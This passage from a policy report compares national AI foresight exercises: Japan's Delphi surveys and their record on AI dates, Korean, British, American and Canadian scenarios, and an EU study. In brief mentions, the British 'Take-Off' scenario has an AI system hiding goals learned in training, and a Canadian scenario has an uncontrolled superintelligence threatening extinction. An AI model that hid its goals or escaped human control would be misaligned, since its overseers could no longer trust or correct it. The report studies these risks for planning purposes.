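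NISTEP's form gives respondents little room to express uncertainty. They tick one box for a single five-year period, whereas Gordon and Helmer had their experts spread probabilities over several periods. Someone who gives a technology a 30% chance by 2035 and a 60% chance by 2050 still has to choose one box. NISTEP then reports the median as a single year, which looks more exact than the answers behind it. A published date of 2038 means roughly the late 2030s, give or take five years.

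"Expert" is also a loose term here. Respondents rate their own knowledge, and "low" includes people who have read a specialist book on the topic or heard a specialist talk about it. That is defensible in a survey designed for breadth, but it matters more for a topic like AGI, about which many people outside the field have opinions.

### Topics close to AGI

NISTEP keeps the roughly 10,000 topics from all twelve surveys in a searchable database. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched it for "AI" and the Japanese term for artificial intelligence and found 122 topics. The 1987 survey had 13 and the 1992 survey had 14. The number then fell to 1 in 2005 and 0 in 2010, before rising to 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in the latest survey. Kishimoto and Tomizawa link the two peaks to the AI booms that began around 1980 and 2010.

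The keyword search found no AI topics in the 2010 exercise, which looked thirty years ahead, even though neural networks began their rapid advance about two years later. A keyword search misses topics on, say, speech recognition that never use the word "AI", so the committees may not have ignored the field entirely. Still, the number of AI topics has followed AI's popularity rather than anticipated it, partly because committees choose the topics several years before the results come out.

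In the latest survey, three topics come closest to AGI and its consequences. They are general-purpose AI at least as good as specialists, AI that can form hypotheses and test them by experiment or proof, and measures to deal with a "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses people. Here are their importance scores beside those of other AI topics:

| Topic in the latest survey | Importance |
|---|---|
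| New jobs and a halving of working hours through AI | 86 |
| Support for making policy | 85 |
| Stopping the spread of disinformation | 85 |
| **General-purpose AI at least as good as specialists** | 79 |
| Social agreement on relations between people and AI | 79 |
| **Measures to deal with a singularity** | 78 |
| AI that can explain its judgements and the grounds for them | 76 |
| AI that proposes protocols for scientific experiments | 73 |
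| **AI that forms and tests hypotheses** | 72 |
| A personal AI dedicated to each individual | 63 |

Kishimoto and Tomizawa don't explain the scale, but one of their older entries shows how it works. They list a score of 89 for a 2019 topic on technology to relieve labour shortages in farming. The same topic scored 1.57 in NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019), on a scale where −2 meant "very low", 1 meant "high" and 2 meant "very high". Converting that scale to run from 0 to 100 turns 1.57 into 89 and "high" into 75. If the latest scores use the same conversion, respondents rated general-purpose AI and preparations for a singularity slightly above "high", and AI that does science slightly below it.

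So the respondents took these subjects seriously but did not rank them highest. Koiwai (2026), in *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測*, lists the five most important topics across all eight fields: the reuse of resources in battery manufacturing, urban flooding after sudden downpours, warnings before a river levee fails, protection of control systems and personal devices from intruders, and forecasts of weather and disaster risk. Koiwai uses a different index, from 0 to 2, so the figures are not comparable with those above. The order makes sense because the question was about importance to Japan now, and Japan has frequent floods and few natural resources.

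The wording of the three topics also limits what any date for them could mean. General-purpose AI "at least as good as specialists" could refer to one system that matches specialists in every field, or to a broad assistant that matches them in many. Kishimoto and Tomizawa grouped the topic with AI secretaries, home doctors and tutors, which suggests they meant the assistant. The singularity topic is about the measures, so its date would be the year the measures exist. A respondent who chose 2040 might expect superintelligence in 2045, or might expect governments to prepare for it even though it will never arrive.

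NISTEP asked for technical and social dates on all three topics. But Kishimoto and Tomizawa report only the importance scores, and Okamura and colleagues list dates for eight other topics. Neither paper gives a Japanese date for AGI, though NISTEP's full Delphi results of May 2025 may contain one.

The closest topic with a date is the creation of new jobs, more varied ways of working and a halving of average working hours through AI, robots and other advanced technology. Okamura and colleagues give 2038 as its year of social realisation. This is a radical forecast if taken literally, because the average Japanese worker would be working half as many hours fourteen years after the survey. But the topic combines three changes, and a respondent who was confident about new jobs and flexible work may have picked an early date without expecting hours to halve.

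In 2019 NISTEP asked about a similar upheaval, in which AI automates most work and about 30% of working-age people no longer have jobs. The 104 people who answered put it in 2036. The topics differ too much to tell whether opinion changed in between. But both dates fall well before 2055, so expecting AI to have a large economic effect within the survey's horizon was mainstream among the people who chose to answer, and it did not require believing in AGI.

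The respondents in Okamura and colleagues' survey also expected a new kind of social security, similar to a universal basic income, in 2041. For 2043, they expected an international agreement on the wellbeing of several species, based on the idea that humans are not the centre of everything. The new social security would come three years after the halving of working hours, so if both dates held, Japan would go through the disruption before it had the safety net.

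### Living alongside AI in 2050

NISTEP sums up its picture of 2050 as *yūkyō chōkyō ni yoru kyōsei*, roughly "living together by blending and crossing boundaries". In it, people live alongside many kinds of beings, including other species, AI and robots, and they accept and enjoy having more than one self.

The picture started with about 260 people, most of them young, who described the futures they wanted. NISTEP condensed their ideas into six visions and then four themes. Forty-six researchers, business people and officials, split between the themes, took part in 14 workshops and wrote three scenarios for each theme: one in which society keeps growing, one in which it collapses and one in which it transforms itself. Eight outside specialists and forty members of the public, who ranged in age from their teens to over seventy, commented on the drafts. The published picture combines the four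 transformation scenarios.

In those scenarios, robots do 70% of the work and people do 30%. The workshop participants kept the 30% to leave room for originality and ideas. Care for others becomes the centre of working life, and people work for their health or for pleasure. AI helps citizens reach agreement on public decisions, and governments test policies in a digital copy of society before adopting them. Intellectual property left by the dead helps to pay for a basic income. Koiwai also highlights that the technologies NISTEP wants include AI and robotics designed to stop short of full automation, so that people stay curious and creative.

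Okamura and colleagues name living with AI and robots as one of the exercise's two main challenges, alongside social division, and ask whether people can do it without losing their creativity and autonomy. In one collapse scenario, people depend on AI until they lose their creativity. In another theme, the outcome depends on whether dividing work between people and machines gives people more breathing space.

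This is a vision in the sense used earlier, so it makes no claim about when AI will reach any level of ability. It does assume a lot about who will be in charge. A society can choose to leave 30% of its work to people only if companies that automate everything don't undercut those that hold back, and if AI stays within the limits people set. In Okamura and colleagues' account, workshop participants worried about what AI does to human character but spent much less time on whether people will still be able to choose, which is the main question once AI far exceeds human ability.

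The Japanese scenarios and the Chinese 2049 report both describe mid-century societies full of robots, but the Chinese contributors imagine ASI making discoveries beyond human reach, while the Japanese participants imagine AI as a companion that helps people understand themselves and each other. Okamura and colleagues recommend that research policy move beyond competition and efficiency. The Japanese scenarios have one clear advantage in method, because NISTEP wrote down how things could go wrong and where they diverge.

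Elsewhere in Japan's government, the Moonshot programme has a more ambitious goal. The programme funds high-risk research aimed at the middle of the century, and one of its first goals, adopted in 2020, is to develop AI robots by 2050 that learn autonomously, adapt to their surroundings, evolve in intelligence and act alongside people. A related target for 2050 is a robotic system that discovers important scientific principles by thinking and acting for itself. These are deadlines for funded research, and officials worked back from them to set targets for 2030.

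The Moonshot goal resembles the Chinese report's self-evolution in a robot body, which the Chinese contributors expect to be partly achieved by 2035. A machine that improves its own intelligence and makes scientific discoveries would meet many definitions of AGI, although neither AGI nor ASI is the stated aim. NISTEP's respondents rated AI that forms and tests hypotheses the least important of the three topics closest to AGI, although the government was already funding something very similar.

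### How the 2019 dates for AI turned out

NISTEP's eleventh survey had 702 topics in seven fields and a horizon of 2050. In its second round, from 16 May to 14 June 2019, 5,352 people answered. Several of its topics describe things that AI can now do, which makes it the best test of whether this method can date progress in AI:

| Topic in the 2019 survey | Respondents | Technical realisation | Social realisation |
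|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting wanted information from free text and conversation | 252 | 2026 | 2029 |
| Generating text, images and sound that seem natural to people | 199 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Dialogue that feels natural to people | 242 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Recognising speech and speakers better than people in natural settings | 195 | 2028 | 2030 |
| An AI secretary that schedules meetings and drafts proposals and reports | 152 | 2027 | 2030 |

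OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Kishimoto and Tomizawa, who work at NISTEP, write that its conversation was natural enough to feel like talking to a person, and that people adopted it remarkably quickly from the start of 2023. Natural dialogue arrived more than five years before the median date for its technical realisation, and was in wide use about seven years before the date for social realisation. Respondents had expected technical realisation to take about nine years from the survey, but it took three and a half.

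Text and image generation arrived early by a similar margin. CRDS's *人工知能研究の新潮流 2025* (2025), a report from the strategy centre of the Japan Science and Technology Agency, dates generative AI's breakthrough to 2022 and notes that it widened the use of AI so much that people speak of AI's "popularisation". Convincing generated sound took a little longer, so the topic as a whole is harder to date than its parts.

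The error is larger under NISTEP's definition of technical realisation, which only requires that researchers can see how to develop something in the laboratory. Text generation had arguably reached that point by 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. That was one year after the survey and seven years before the median date.

The form offered "2025 or earlier" followed by 2026–2030, so the typical answer for dialogue was one option too late, which is not a serious error in a survey spanning thirty years. Surveys of AI researchers, who should know more, have also put milestones too late. The median also doesn't show who chose the earlier option, and they may have included the people closest to the research. NISTEP's 2019 summary gives one median per topic and no separate figure for specialists, whereas Zhou and colleagues gave more weight to people who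 knew a technology well.

The choice of box was also less informative than it seems. Of the 107 topics in the computing and services field, 84 had a technical date between 2026 and 2030, seven to eleven years ahead. For social realisation, 59 fell in the same five years and 45 in the next five. Respondents did distinguish between topics, placing quantum technologies later and machine-learning tools for beginners earlier. But with so many technical dates in the same five years, many of the answers probably reflect a general feeling that interesting technology is about a decade away.

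They also expected technologies to spread quickly. The longest gap between technical and social realisation in the field was six years, for everyday payments in cryptocurrency. For most of the AI topics above, it was two or three years. ChatGPT was faster than that, because OpenAI released it to the public free, online and in Japanese within months of finishing the model.

The respondents ranked generation ninth in importance among the eleven topics under data science and AI, with a score of 0.74 on a scale from −2 to 2. Extracting information from text came first, with 1.28. A government that had used the survey to choose where to invest would have had no reason to favour generation, the technology that was about to change the field. For such a decision, an error in the ranking matters more than an error of five years in a date.

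NISTEP's *科学技術予測調査について* (2019) assumed that there would be no world war, catastrophic disaster or large change in international conditions. Covid-19 broke that assumption within a year, and NISTEP ran a follow-up to the 2019 survey in 2021. Koiwai reports that a topic on ultra-light sensors that quickly detect infection in places such as aircraft cabins rose in importance from 1.00 to 1.44 and entered the top ten in sixth place. Judgements of importance can change that much in two years, so the 2024 scores for AI topics may also partly reflect their timing, since NISTEP collected them less than two years after ChatGPT's release.

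### How many older forecasts came true

Yokoo, in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, points out that no other country has an unbroken series of surveys like Japan's. It is therefore possible to check forecasts that are decades old. The Institute for Future Engineering's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011) shows how assessors judged the topics of the first five surveys about twenty years after each one:

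| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The usual success rate of about two-thirds is the sum of the first two columns. The simple average across the five surveys is 72% for the two columns combined and 19% for full realisation alone. The gap is wider for the 1992 survey, at 68% against 10%.

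"Partly realised" is so common because many topics contain several conditions, and each added condition makes a topic more likely to come partly true but less likely to come fully true. In one 2019 topic, AI automates most work and about 30% of working-age people have no job. If by 2039 AI does most office work but employment has not fallen, an assessor could reasonably call the topic partly realised, even though the forecast was wrong about employment, the part that matters most to a finance ministry.

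When the assessors later returned to surveys from the 1990s, they looked for published evidence that each topic had been realised and asked experts about the unclear cases. This procedure was sensible, but it still required difficult judgements about how much of a topic had to exist before it counted as realised.

The surveys covered about the next thirty years, but the assessors checked the results after about twenty, so some topics marked "not realised" were not yet due. Others count as fully realised although they arrived years late. The table doesn't show which effect is larger.

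The share of topics fully realised fell with every survey, from 28% to 10%. Perhaps the later committees chose harder topics. While Japan was still catching up, many topics may have described things foreign laboratories had almost achieved. By 1992 Japanese industry was at the frontier in several fields, where there was less to copy. If that explanation is right, the later, lower figures are the better guide to AGI, because nobody has built it yet.

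A realisation rate covers only the topics that a committee thought to include, so it misses any technologies the survey left out. The 2010 survey, for example, had no topics that used the term "AI", so it has no failed forecasts under that term.

### What changes between the rounds

In *第10回科学技術予測調査 分野別科学技術予測の詳細分析*, Yokoo and Koshiba (2016) of NISTEP measured how much the answers changed between the two rounds of its tenth survey, published in 2015. The spread of answers narrowed for about half of the topics. For about a fifth, the predicted date moved two or three years later.

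That effect is modest, but its direction matters. If a second round tends to push dates back, it makes forecasts worse whenever the first round was already too late, as the 2019 dates for dialogue and text generation were. Yokoo and Koshiba studied a different survey, so it is not known whether the feedback in 2019 made those two dates later.

The median date can also shift between rounds because some respondents drop out. About a fifth of first-round respondents in 2019, and slightly more in 2024, did not answer the second round. If people who expected early dates were more likely to drop out, the median would move later even if no one who stayed changed their answer.

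In its 2025 presentation, the ministry credits Delphi with freeing people from the influence of status, authority and the mood of a meeting. But it also warns that the method buries minority opinions, raising the concern that it has trouble identifying breakthroughs. NISTEP's guide for the 2024 survey contains the same warning.

Suppose that, of the 242 people who estimated in 2019 when natural dialogue would arrive, 30 worked on large language models and expected it by 2023, while the other 212 all chose 2028. The 30 would have been right, but the published median would have been 2028, with no sign of their earlier date. In the second round, they would also have learned that most of their colleagues disagreed, which would have given them a reason to doubt their answer even though they had better information.

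Gordon and Helmer's panel saw the minority's reasons. NISTEP's respondents can add a comment of up to 250 characters, but the guide describes the feedback between rounds as the group's tallied results. Exchanging arguments across hundreds of topics and thousands of respondents would be a huge job, so the survey loses the part of the original method most likely to keep a well-informed minority from being overlooked.

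NISTEP has another way to preserve unusual ideas. Since 2020 it has repeatedly asked its network of about 1,600 experts to name promising technologies. It now also asks separately for "signs", meaning technologies that may not be feasible but would bring great change if they worked. The 2023 round collected 652 promising technologies and 183 signs. Kurogi plotted the answers from three rounds on a map built from 73,276 Japanese research grants, and found that AI attracted attention from experts in many fields outside computing. Each idea is recorded separately, so unusual ones aren't lost in an average. But one person's entry doesn't show how likely the idea is, and officials still have to decide which of the 183 signs to take seriously.

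### South Korea's survey

South Korea's national foresight closely resembles Japan's. Okamura's slides *個々人の多様な価値観に基づく「ありたい」未来像の共創* (2024) list a Korean exercise from 1993, and the country has repeated it roughly every five years. The Korea Institute of Science and Technology Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP) runs it for the science ministry. The sixth edition, from the early 2020s, covers the period to 2045.

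KISTEP starts from social trends and problems, and expert panels then identify technologies that could address them. It uses a Delphi survey to ask experts when each technology will become feasible and when it will come into use, much like NISTEP's technical and social realisation. In recent editions, KISTEP has also estimated "tipping points" for selected technologies, the moments when adoption takes off. This is useful for AI because it distinguishes the arrival of the first paying customers from the period when most workplaces change.

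Comparing the two countries' dates for AGI would require the full topic lists of both surveys, including each topic's exact wording and year. Some of the difference would come from how far ahead each survey looks. An expert who expects general-purpose AI in 2050 can give that answer in Japan's survey, where the last dated period ends in 2055, but not in a survey that stops at 2045.

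## Britain, the United States and Canada: scenarios and security outlooks

Japan and South Korea ask thousands of experts to estimate the year each technology will arrive. Officials in Britain and Canada, and the American intelligence agencies, mostly treat AGI as a possibility and ask how they should prepare for it. The British government's five scenarios of June 2026 are the most detailed. In three of them, AI matches or outperforms most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030, but the government doesn't assign a probability to any of the five. The main exception to this approach is an American commission, which in 2024 urged Congress to fund a programme to build AGI.

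### How Britain built its scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, made its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. It worked quickly so that the material would be ready for the AI Safety Summit that November, and published the full set only in April 2025. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the team consulted more than 70 experts and worked in four steps:

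1. It listed 27 things that were both important and uncertain, and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.
2. For each uncertainty it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI improves gradually and only responds to requests, under human oversight. The high end is "Initial AGI", which can act without human input, improve itself and set its own goals.
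3. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties make 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other, threw out the combinations that made no sense, and had 13 left.
4. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting, and the team wrote a story for each.

Two of those five scenarios had the top capability score. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", powerful but erratic open-source models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", AI has spread through the economy, and one system may have become so general that nobody can test it for everything it might do. The team noted that many experts doubted AGI would arrive soon.

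In 2026 the office rewrote the set with the AI Security Institute and the science ministry. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) keeps the original method but separates job losses from adoption, which makes six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5:

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Capability | Adoption | Job displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks; progress slowed after 2028 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
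| Open Frontier | Equally capable, but freely downloadable models have nearly caught up with the best | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | Matches an average person at most cognitive tasks; people still oversee most work | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | Equally capable from 2029; companies automate whole roles | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

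The number of scenarios that contain AGI depends on the definition. The glossary defines AGI as human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks, and by that standard the last three scenarios have it by 2030. In an annex, the team also uses a stricter definition from the Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI, which requires a system to perform any cognitive task a person can. Only Take-Off comes close to meeting it. Take-Off is also the nearest to ASI, with AI research automated and each generation of systems speeding up work on the next. Its leading system hides goals that it picked up in training.

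The team doesn't label any scenario "AGI" and advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on the term, because AI could transform society well before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived. The team thinks AGI could come before 2030 if current techniques keep improving fast enough, or much later if the transformer, the design behind today's language models, turns out to have fundamental limits.

The whole capability scale moved up between the two sets. The highest level in the 2023 set was "initial AGI", whereas in the 2026 set AI that matches an average person at most cognitive tasks is in the middle. Even the lowest score in the new set represents systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The team replaced the scenario "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn" because it no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively.

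### What the British scenarios got right and wrong

The first set can now be compared with events. It correctly anticipated that a few large companies would stay at the frontier. Two of its scenarios also involve widely available models, and in one of these authoritarian states run their own. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs, and Chinese companies have since led in models that anyone can download. The 2023 evidence named Falcon and Mistral, neither of them Chinese, as the open models to watch, but a department that had planned for the two scenarios with widely available models would have been reasonably well prepared.

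The 2023 team meant the low end of its capability scale as the least that 2030 might bring, but AI passed it about four years early. The low end described systems limited to "call and response". By February 2026, the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a success rate of around 50%. In March 2024, the equivalent task length was about four minutes. Both time estimates come from METR, a research group that tests AI systems.

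The 2026 scenarios are too new to check in the same way, but their labels imply a forecast. The team sorts them by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off "based on current trends". Progress continues in two of them, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, so the team is in effect predicting that, on current trends, AI will match an average person at most cognitive tasks by 2030.

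In those two scenarios, AI also completes tasks that take an experienced person a month or longer. The Government Office for Science cites an estimate that the length of task AI can handle doubles about every seven months. A working month is roughly 160 hours, which is a little under four doublings from 12 hours, so AI would reach it in spring 2028 at that rate. The team warns against this kind of extrapolation because METR's measure covers well-defined software tasks and requires success only half the time. The warning is fair, since the scenarios require reliable work in much messier settings. But it means that "continued" progress already falls short of the extrapolated trend, and the team doesn't show by how much.

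The new set also lacks a scenario in which extremely capable AI stays under control, so departments can no longer test plans against one. In 2023, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge combined the highest capability with a safety score of 4, but its successor, Take-Off, scores 1 on security. No scenario shows very capable AI going largely unused, although the team acknowledges that laws, habits or costs could have that effect. All five leave out new action by the British government so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes.

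### British defence planning to 2055

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) looks 25 years further ahead and gives advanced AI a smaller role. It is the seventh edition of a series that began in 2003. According to the UK Defence Journal, it runs to 456 pages and came out on 27 September 2024. It starts from the premise that "predicting the future is impossible", and its findings are not official policy.

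They identify six drivers of change and 22 trends, none of which is AGI. The closest is that societies and economies will become more automated and more dependent on AI. The summary's questions about technology are whether computer chips will keep improving at their historical rate, how far the physical and virtual worlds will merge, and whether people will come to think and behave differently.

The outlook also contains five scenarios, which the UK Ministry of Defence describes as pathways to a future world order. In one, Russia wins the war in Ukraine and China leads the world. Unlike the Government Office for Science's scenarios, which vary in what AI can do, these vary in who holds power. The outlook does forecast fiercer competition for technology and growing power for large corporations, and both were evident in the AI industry of 2025 and 2026.

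But these headline trends give someone planning a ship that will serve until 2055 no reason to ask what happens if machines outperform naval officers at planning a battle in 2035. The planner would need the civilian scenarios for that. Defence officials know about the 2026 set because they took part in its workshops.

### American outlooks and the call for an AGI programme

Every four years, the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-term analysis for the American intelligence community, publishes an unclassified study of the world about two decades ahead. The latest edition, *Global Trends 2040*, came out in 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence thought it could offer projections "with a reasonable degree of confidence" on four subjects: technology, demographics, environment and economics.

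That confidence didn't extend to AGI, defined as a system that may in future match or exceed a person's capacity to understand and learn. A chart running from 1970 to 2060 shows narrow AI progressing from aircraft autopilots and antilock brakes through spam filters to facial recognition and self-driving cars. AGI appears above them, undated, with a note that its "emergence and capability are unclear". The paper doesn't discuss what the world would look like if AGI arrived.

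They are much more definite about narrow AI. By 2040 they expect it to benefit almost every aspect of life, transform nearly all industries, and make teams of people and machines common at work. They also expect authoritarian governments to use AI for surveillance, and they expect countries that build it into their armed forces to gain strong advantages.

Some of this had happened by 2026, 14 years early. The paper correctly predicted the rivalry between the United States and China over technology, the use of faked video to push a story, and AI's disruption of work. It did not predict the shift to general-purpose AI. Every example on its chart does one job, but by late 2025 about 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT, a single system that can write, program, translate and give advice. The paper also predicted that "data will be king" and mentioned computing power only in passing, but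 access to advanced chips has since become one of the main disputes between the United States and China.

Two years earlier, in 2019, AI researchers had set out their own plans in a 20-year roadmap published by the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research in the United States, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Its three themes were how AI systems could combine separate abilities into one integrated intelligence, interact meaningfully with people, and learn while knowing the limits of their own knowledge. Progress on all three would bring AGI much closer. But the roadmap was a case for public investment, including national research centres and shared platforms, and its milestones depended on that funding. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 came instead from a few private companies.

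The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued its recommendations in November 2024. The first was that Congress should fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to race to acquire AGI. The commission proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI in defence procurement.

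The intelligence analysts had treated AGI as an open question, and the researchers had treated its components as problems to work on. The commission made AGI a national goal and recommended racing for it, but set no deadline and did not estimate how far away it was. The case for a race depends on that estimate. If AGI is three years away, a crash programme may decide who gets it first. If it is thirty years away, the same programme could spend heavily on methods that never lead to AGI, while giving China a reason to start its own.

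No federal body appears to have published a dated expectation of AGI since then. A new edition of Global Trends was due in 2025, but that August the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she was closing the unit that wrote the series, and her office rejected the draft as politically biased. The armed forces have their own outlooks, including the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Global Futures Report*, which describes a "Transformational" future in which breakthroughs in gene editing and space, with help from autonomous systems and AI, reshape the balance of power.

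Zweibelson (2026) comes closest to giving a date. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, he expects AI that exceeds human cognitive ability within "the next decade or less" and argues that it will immediately overturn strategic thought. This is one scholar's opinion and does not represent a Marine Corps position.

### Canada's security workshop

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa to discuss what advanced AI could mean for national security. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. The hosts were the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote up the results for CIGI in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026). The conclusions are their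 own and don't bind the government.

Their scenarios come from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves (five possibilities, from a stall to exponential growth), whether people can control it (yes or no), and how many developers are at the frontier (many, two or one). These make 30 combinations, from which they chose five:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Hardly better than today's, but more reliable | Criminals and hostile states misuse it |
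| Precarious Precipice | Just short of AGI | Countries fall behind, or hand over too many decisions to AI |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more ASIs under human control | War between their owners |
| Hyperpower | One ASI under human control | Permanent tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | One or more ASIs that nobody controls | Human extinction |

Three of the five scenarios contain ASI, but this does not mean the authors give it a 60% chance. They deliberately favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. They included two with controllable ASI because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it, although the authors considered such control "highly unlikely".

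None of the five scenarios stops at AGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota left that outcome out because they think AGI would be short-lived. In their view, once one human-level system exists, its owner can run many copies at high speed, and ASI follows almost at once. The Chinese 2049 report puts 19 years between the first AGI prototypes and ASI. If its timeline is closer to the truth, government officials will spend much of their careers in a world that the Canadian officials never rehearsed, with machines as capable as people but not vastly more so.

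The discussions were most specific about how countries would react to one another. The group that imagined an American company with the only ASI thought the first danger was nuclear war, because a rival might strike before the gap became too wide. Its members also thought that believing somebody had ASI could start a conflict, whether or not the belief was true. The group on AI Stall concluded that wider use of existing tools alone would transform national security.

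One version of Hypercompetition is directly relevant to the American commission's proposal. In it, the United States and China each bring their AI companies under state control, possibly through an "AGI Manhattan Project", and each ends up with an ASI. Participants compared the result to the Cold War and expected cyberattacks, fights over chips and other resources, and perhaps pre-emptive action by a side that had misjudged its position. These are risks that the commission's case for racing has to overcome, and Canada would face them too, but the scenario doesn't show that an American programme would lead to war.

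The main finding is that governments must prepare for the full range of scenarios, including AGI or ASI within five years. The paper presents this timeline as a possibility, not a forecast. It argues that even if the chance were only 5%, the consequences would be so large that having no plan would be irresponsible.

Parts of the exercise were out of date by the time CIGI published it. In the original grid, a stall meant that AI in 2030 would be similar to AI in 2025. The published description compares it with AI in 2026 instead, and calls the assumption highly unrealistic. In Precarious Precipice, AI agents in 2030 complete programming tasks that would take an expert several hours or days. By February 2026, AI could already complete 12-hour tasks on METR's measure, although it failed about half the time. The scenario was meant to show four more years of rapid progress, but the software abilities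 it describes are close to those AI had in the year of publication.

### Can a scenario without a probability be wrong?

A government that publishes five scenarios without saying how likely each one is can claim to have been right whatever happens, because it has one scenario in which AI stalls and another in which it takes off. A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 takes a risk that the scenario writer avoids, because people can judge her record over many such forecasts.

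The Government Office for Science replies that its scenarios are tools for testing policy. For example, a retraining scheme for office workers might do well in Augmented Growth, where many new jobs appear, and fail in Transformation Economy, where only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. Policymakers can learn this before the scheme starts without knowing how likely either scenario is. The office also argues that when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, calculating probabilities can't remove the uncertainty.

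Scenarios can fail, so the objection is too strong in one respect. Events can move outside the range a set covers, as happened with the low end of Britain's first set and the original version of Canada's stall scenario. A set can also omit what turns out to matter most, as the chart in Global Trends 2040 omitted general-purpose assistants. These failures are easier to see when scenarios describe specific abilities by a specific year, as the British and Canadian ones mostly do.

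Even a scenario that comes true may not help a government much. The National Intelligence Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* says its analysts had imagined a pandemic in earlier editions but lacked a full picture of how much disruption it could cause. It is hard to tell whether the British AI scenarios have led to better decisions. The office reports that departments use them widely, but its one published case study, from the Department of Health and Social Care, describes the procedure without naming a policy that changed.

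That case also shows how choosing among scenarios can reintroduce judgements about probability. The health department took highly capable AI as a starting assumption and tested its strategy only against Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That may have been right, but setting aside both scenarios in which AI slows down means judging that a slowdown is unlikely or matters less, and nobody had to quantify or defend that judgement. If the department spends money in expectation of AI that arrives ten years late, patients will be worse off.

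The reply is weakest when a government has to choose between measures. Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide theirs into "no regrets" actions, which help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which help in only one. They recommend starting on both because acting now takes relatively few resources. That is plausible for better emergency planning or whistleblower protection. But one bet, for AI Stall, is to speed up AI adoption by removing regulations, and another, for Precarious Precipice, is to agree international limits on how much of society to automate. A government can prepare for both but can't fully do both, and choosing between them requires a view on which scenario is more likely. Their own argument for preparing at all also depends on probability, since it is persuasive at 5% but would not be at one in a million.

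The stories themselves are poorly suited to probabilities. Slow Burn includes a market correction in 2028, populist campaigns against AI and a particular pattern of Chinese progress, and the chance of all those details coming true together is close to zero. The scenarios also overlap, so their probabilities would not add up to 100%. The three underlying capability trajectories avoid both problems because they are ordered and tied to a date. A panel could estimate the chance that AI in 2030 will still outperform people at only a minority of cognitive tasks, match an average person at most of them, or outperform experts at nearly all.

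Metaculus users give even odds of general AI by April 2030, while forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply only about a 20% chance that AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals across non-physical work by 2039. Publishing both figures next to Take-Off would show a department that serious forecasters disagree about how soon to expect something like it, and that few would rule it out. The department could still run the same stress test, but with a better idea of how much to spend in response.

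Setting dates for warning signs would also help. The Government Office for Science already suggests that officials ask how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would need to measure. If AI can reliably complete month-long projects outside software by the end of 2028, the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios will be hard to defend, and departments could stop planning for them two years before 2030.

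## The European Union and the OECD: several possible rates of progress

In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published scenarios for AI in 2030 that range from a complete stall to superintelligence, and it considers all of them plausible. The European Commission's own study looks ten years further ahead but is mainly about how Europe can gain more from AI. One of the five scenarios that experts developed for the Commission includes AGI in 2040, but gives no earlier date for its arrival.

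### The Commission's futures for 2040

The Commission hired a group of research institutes and consultancies for the study, which began in January 2025. According to *The Futures of AI* by Fraunhofer ISI, a German institute for innovation research, the project was to examine how European industries adopt AI, how AI affects research and innovation, and what policymakers could do. The researchers studied trends in AI, mapped its use by sector and drew policy recommendations from scenarios. Fraunhofer ISI ran the scenario work as a short "sprint" with experts and Commission representatives.

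Cuhls, the foresight researcher who called it "nonsense" to judge foresight by its predictions, organised the sprint. Beckert and Cuhls, in *What can Europe's AI-future look like?*, describe the five scenarios that came out of it:

| Scenario for 2040 | What happens to AI | Where Europe ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Europe leads an AI revolution | New methods outdo the language models in which other regions have invested billions | Ahead of the United States and China |
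| Safety first | A serious accident makes the public demand safety, and specialised AI spreads step by step | Successful with trustworthy AI |
| A rearmed EU | Governments invest heavily in military AI, infrastructure and training | In the leading group |
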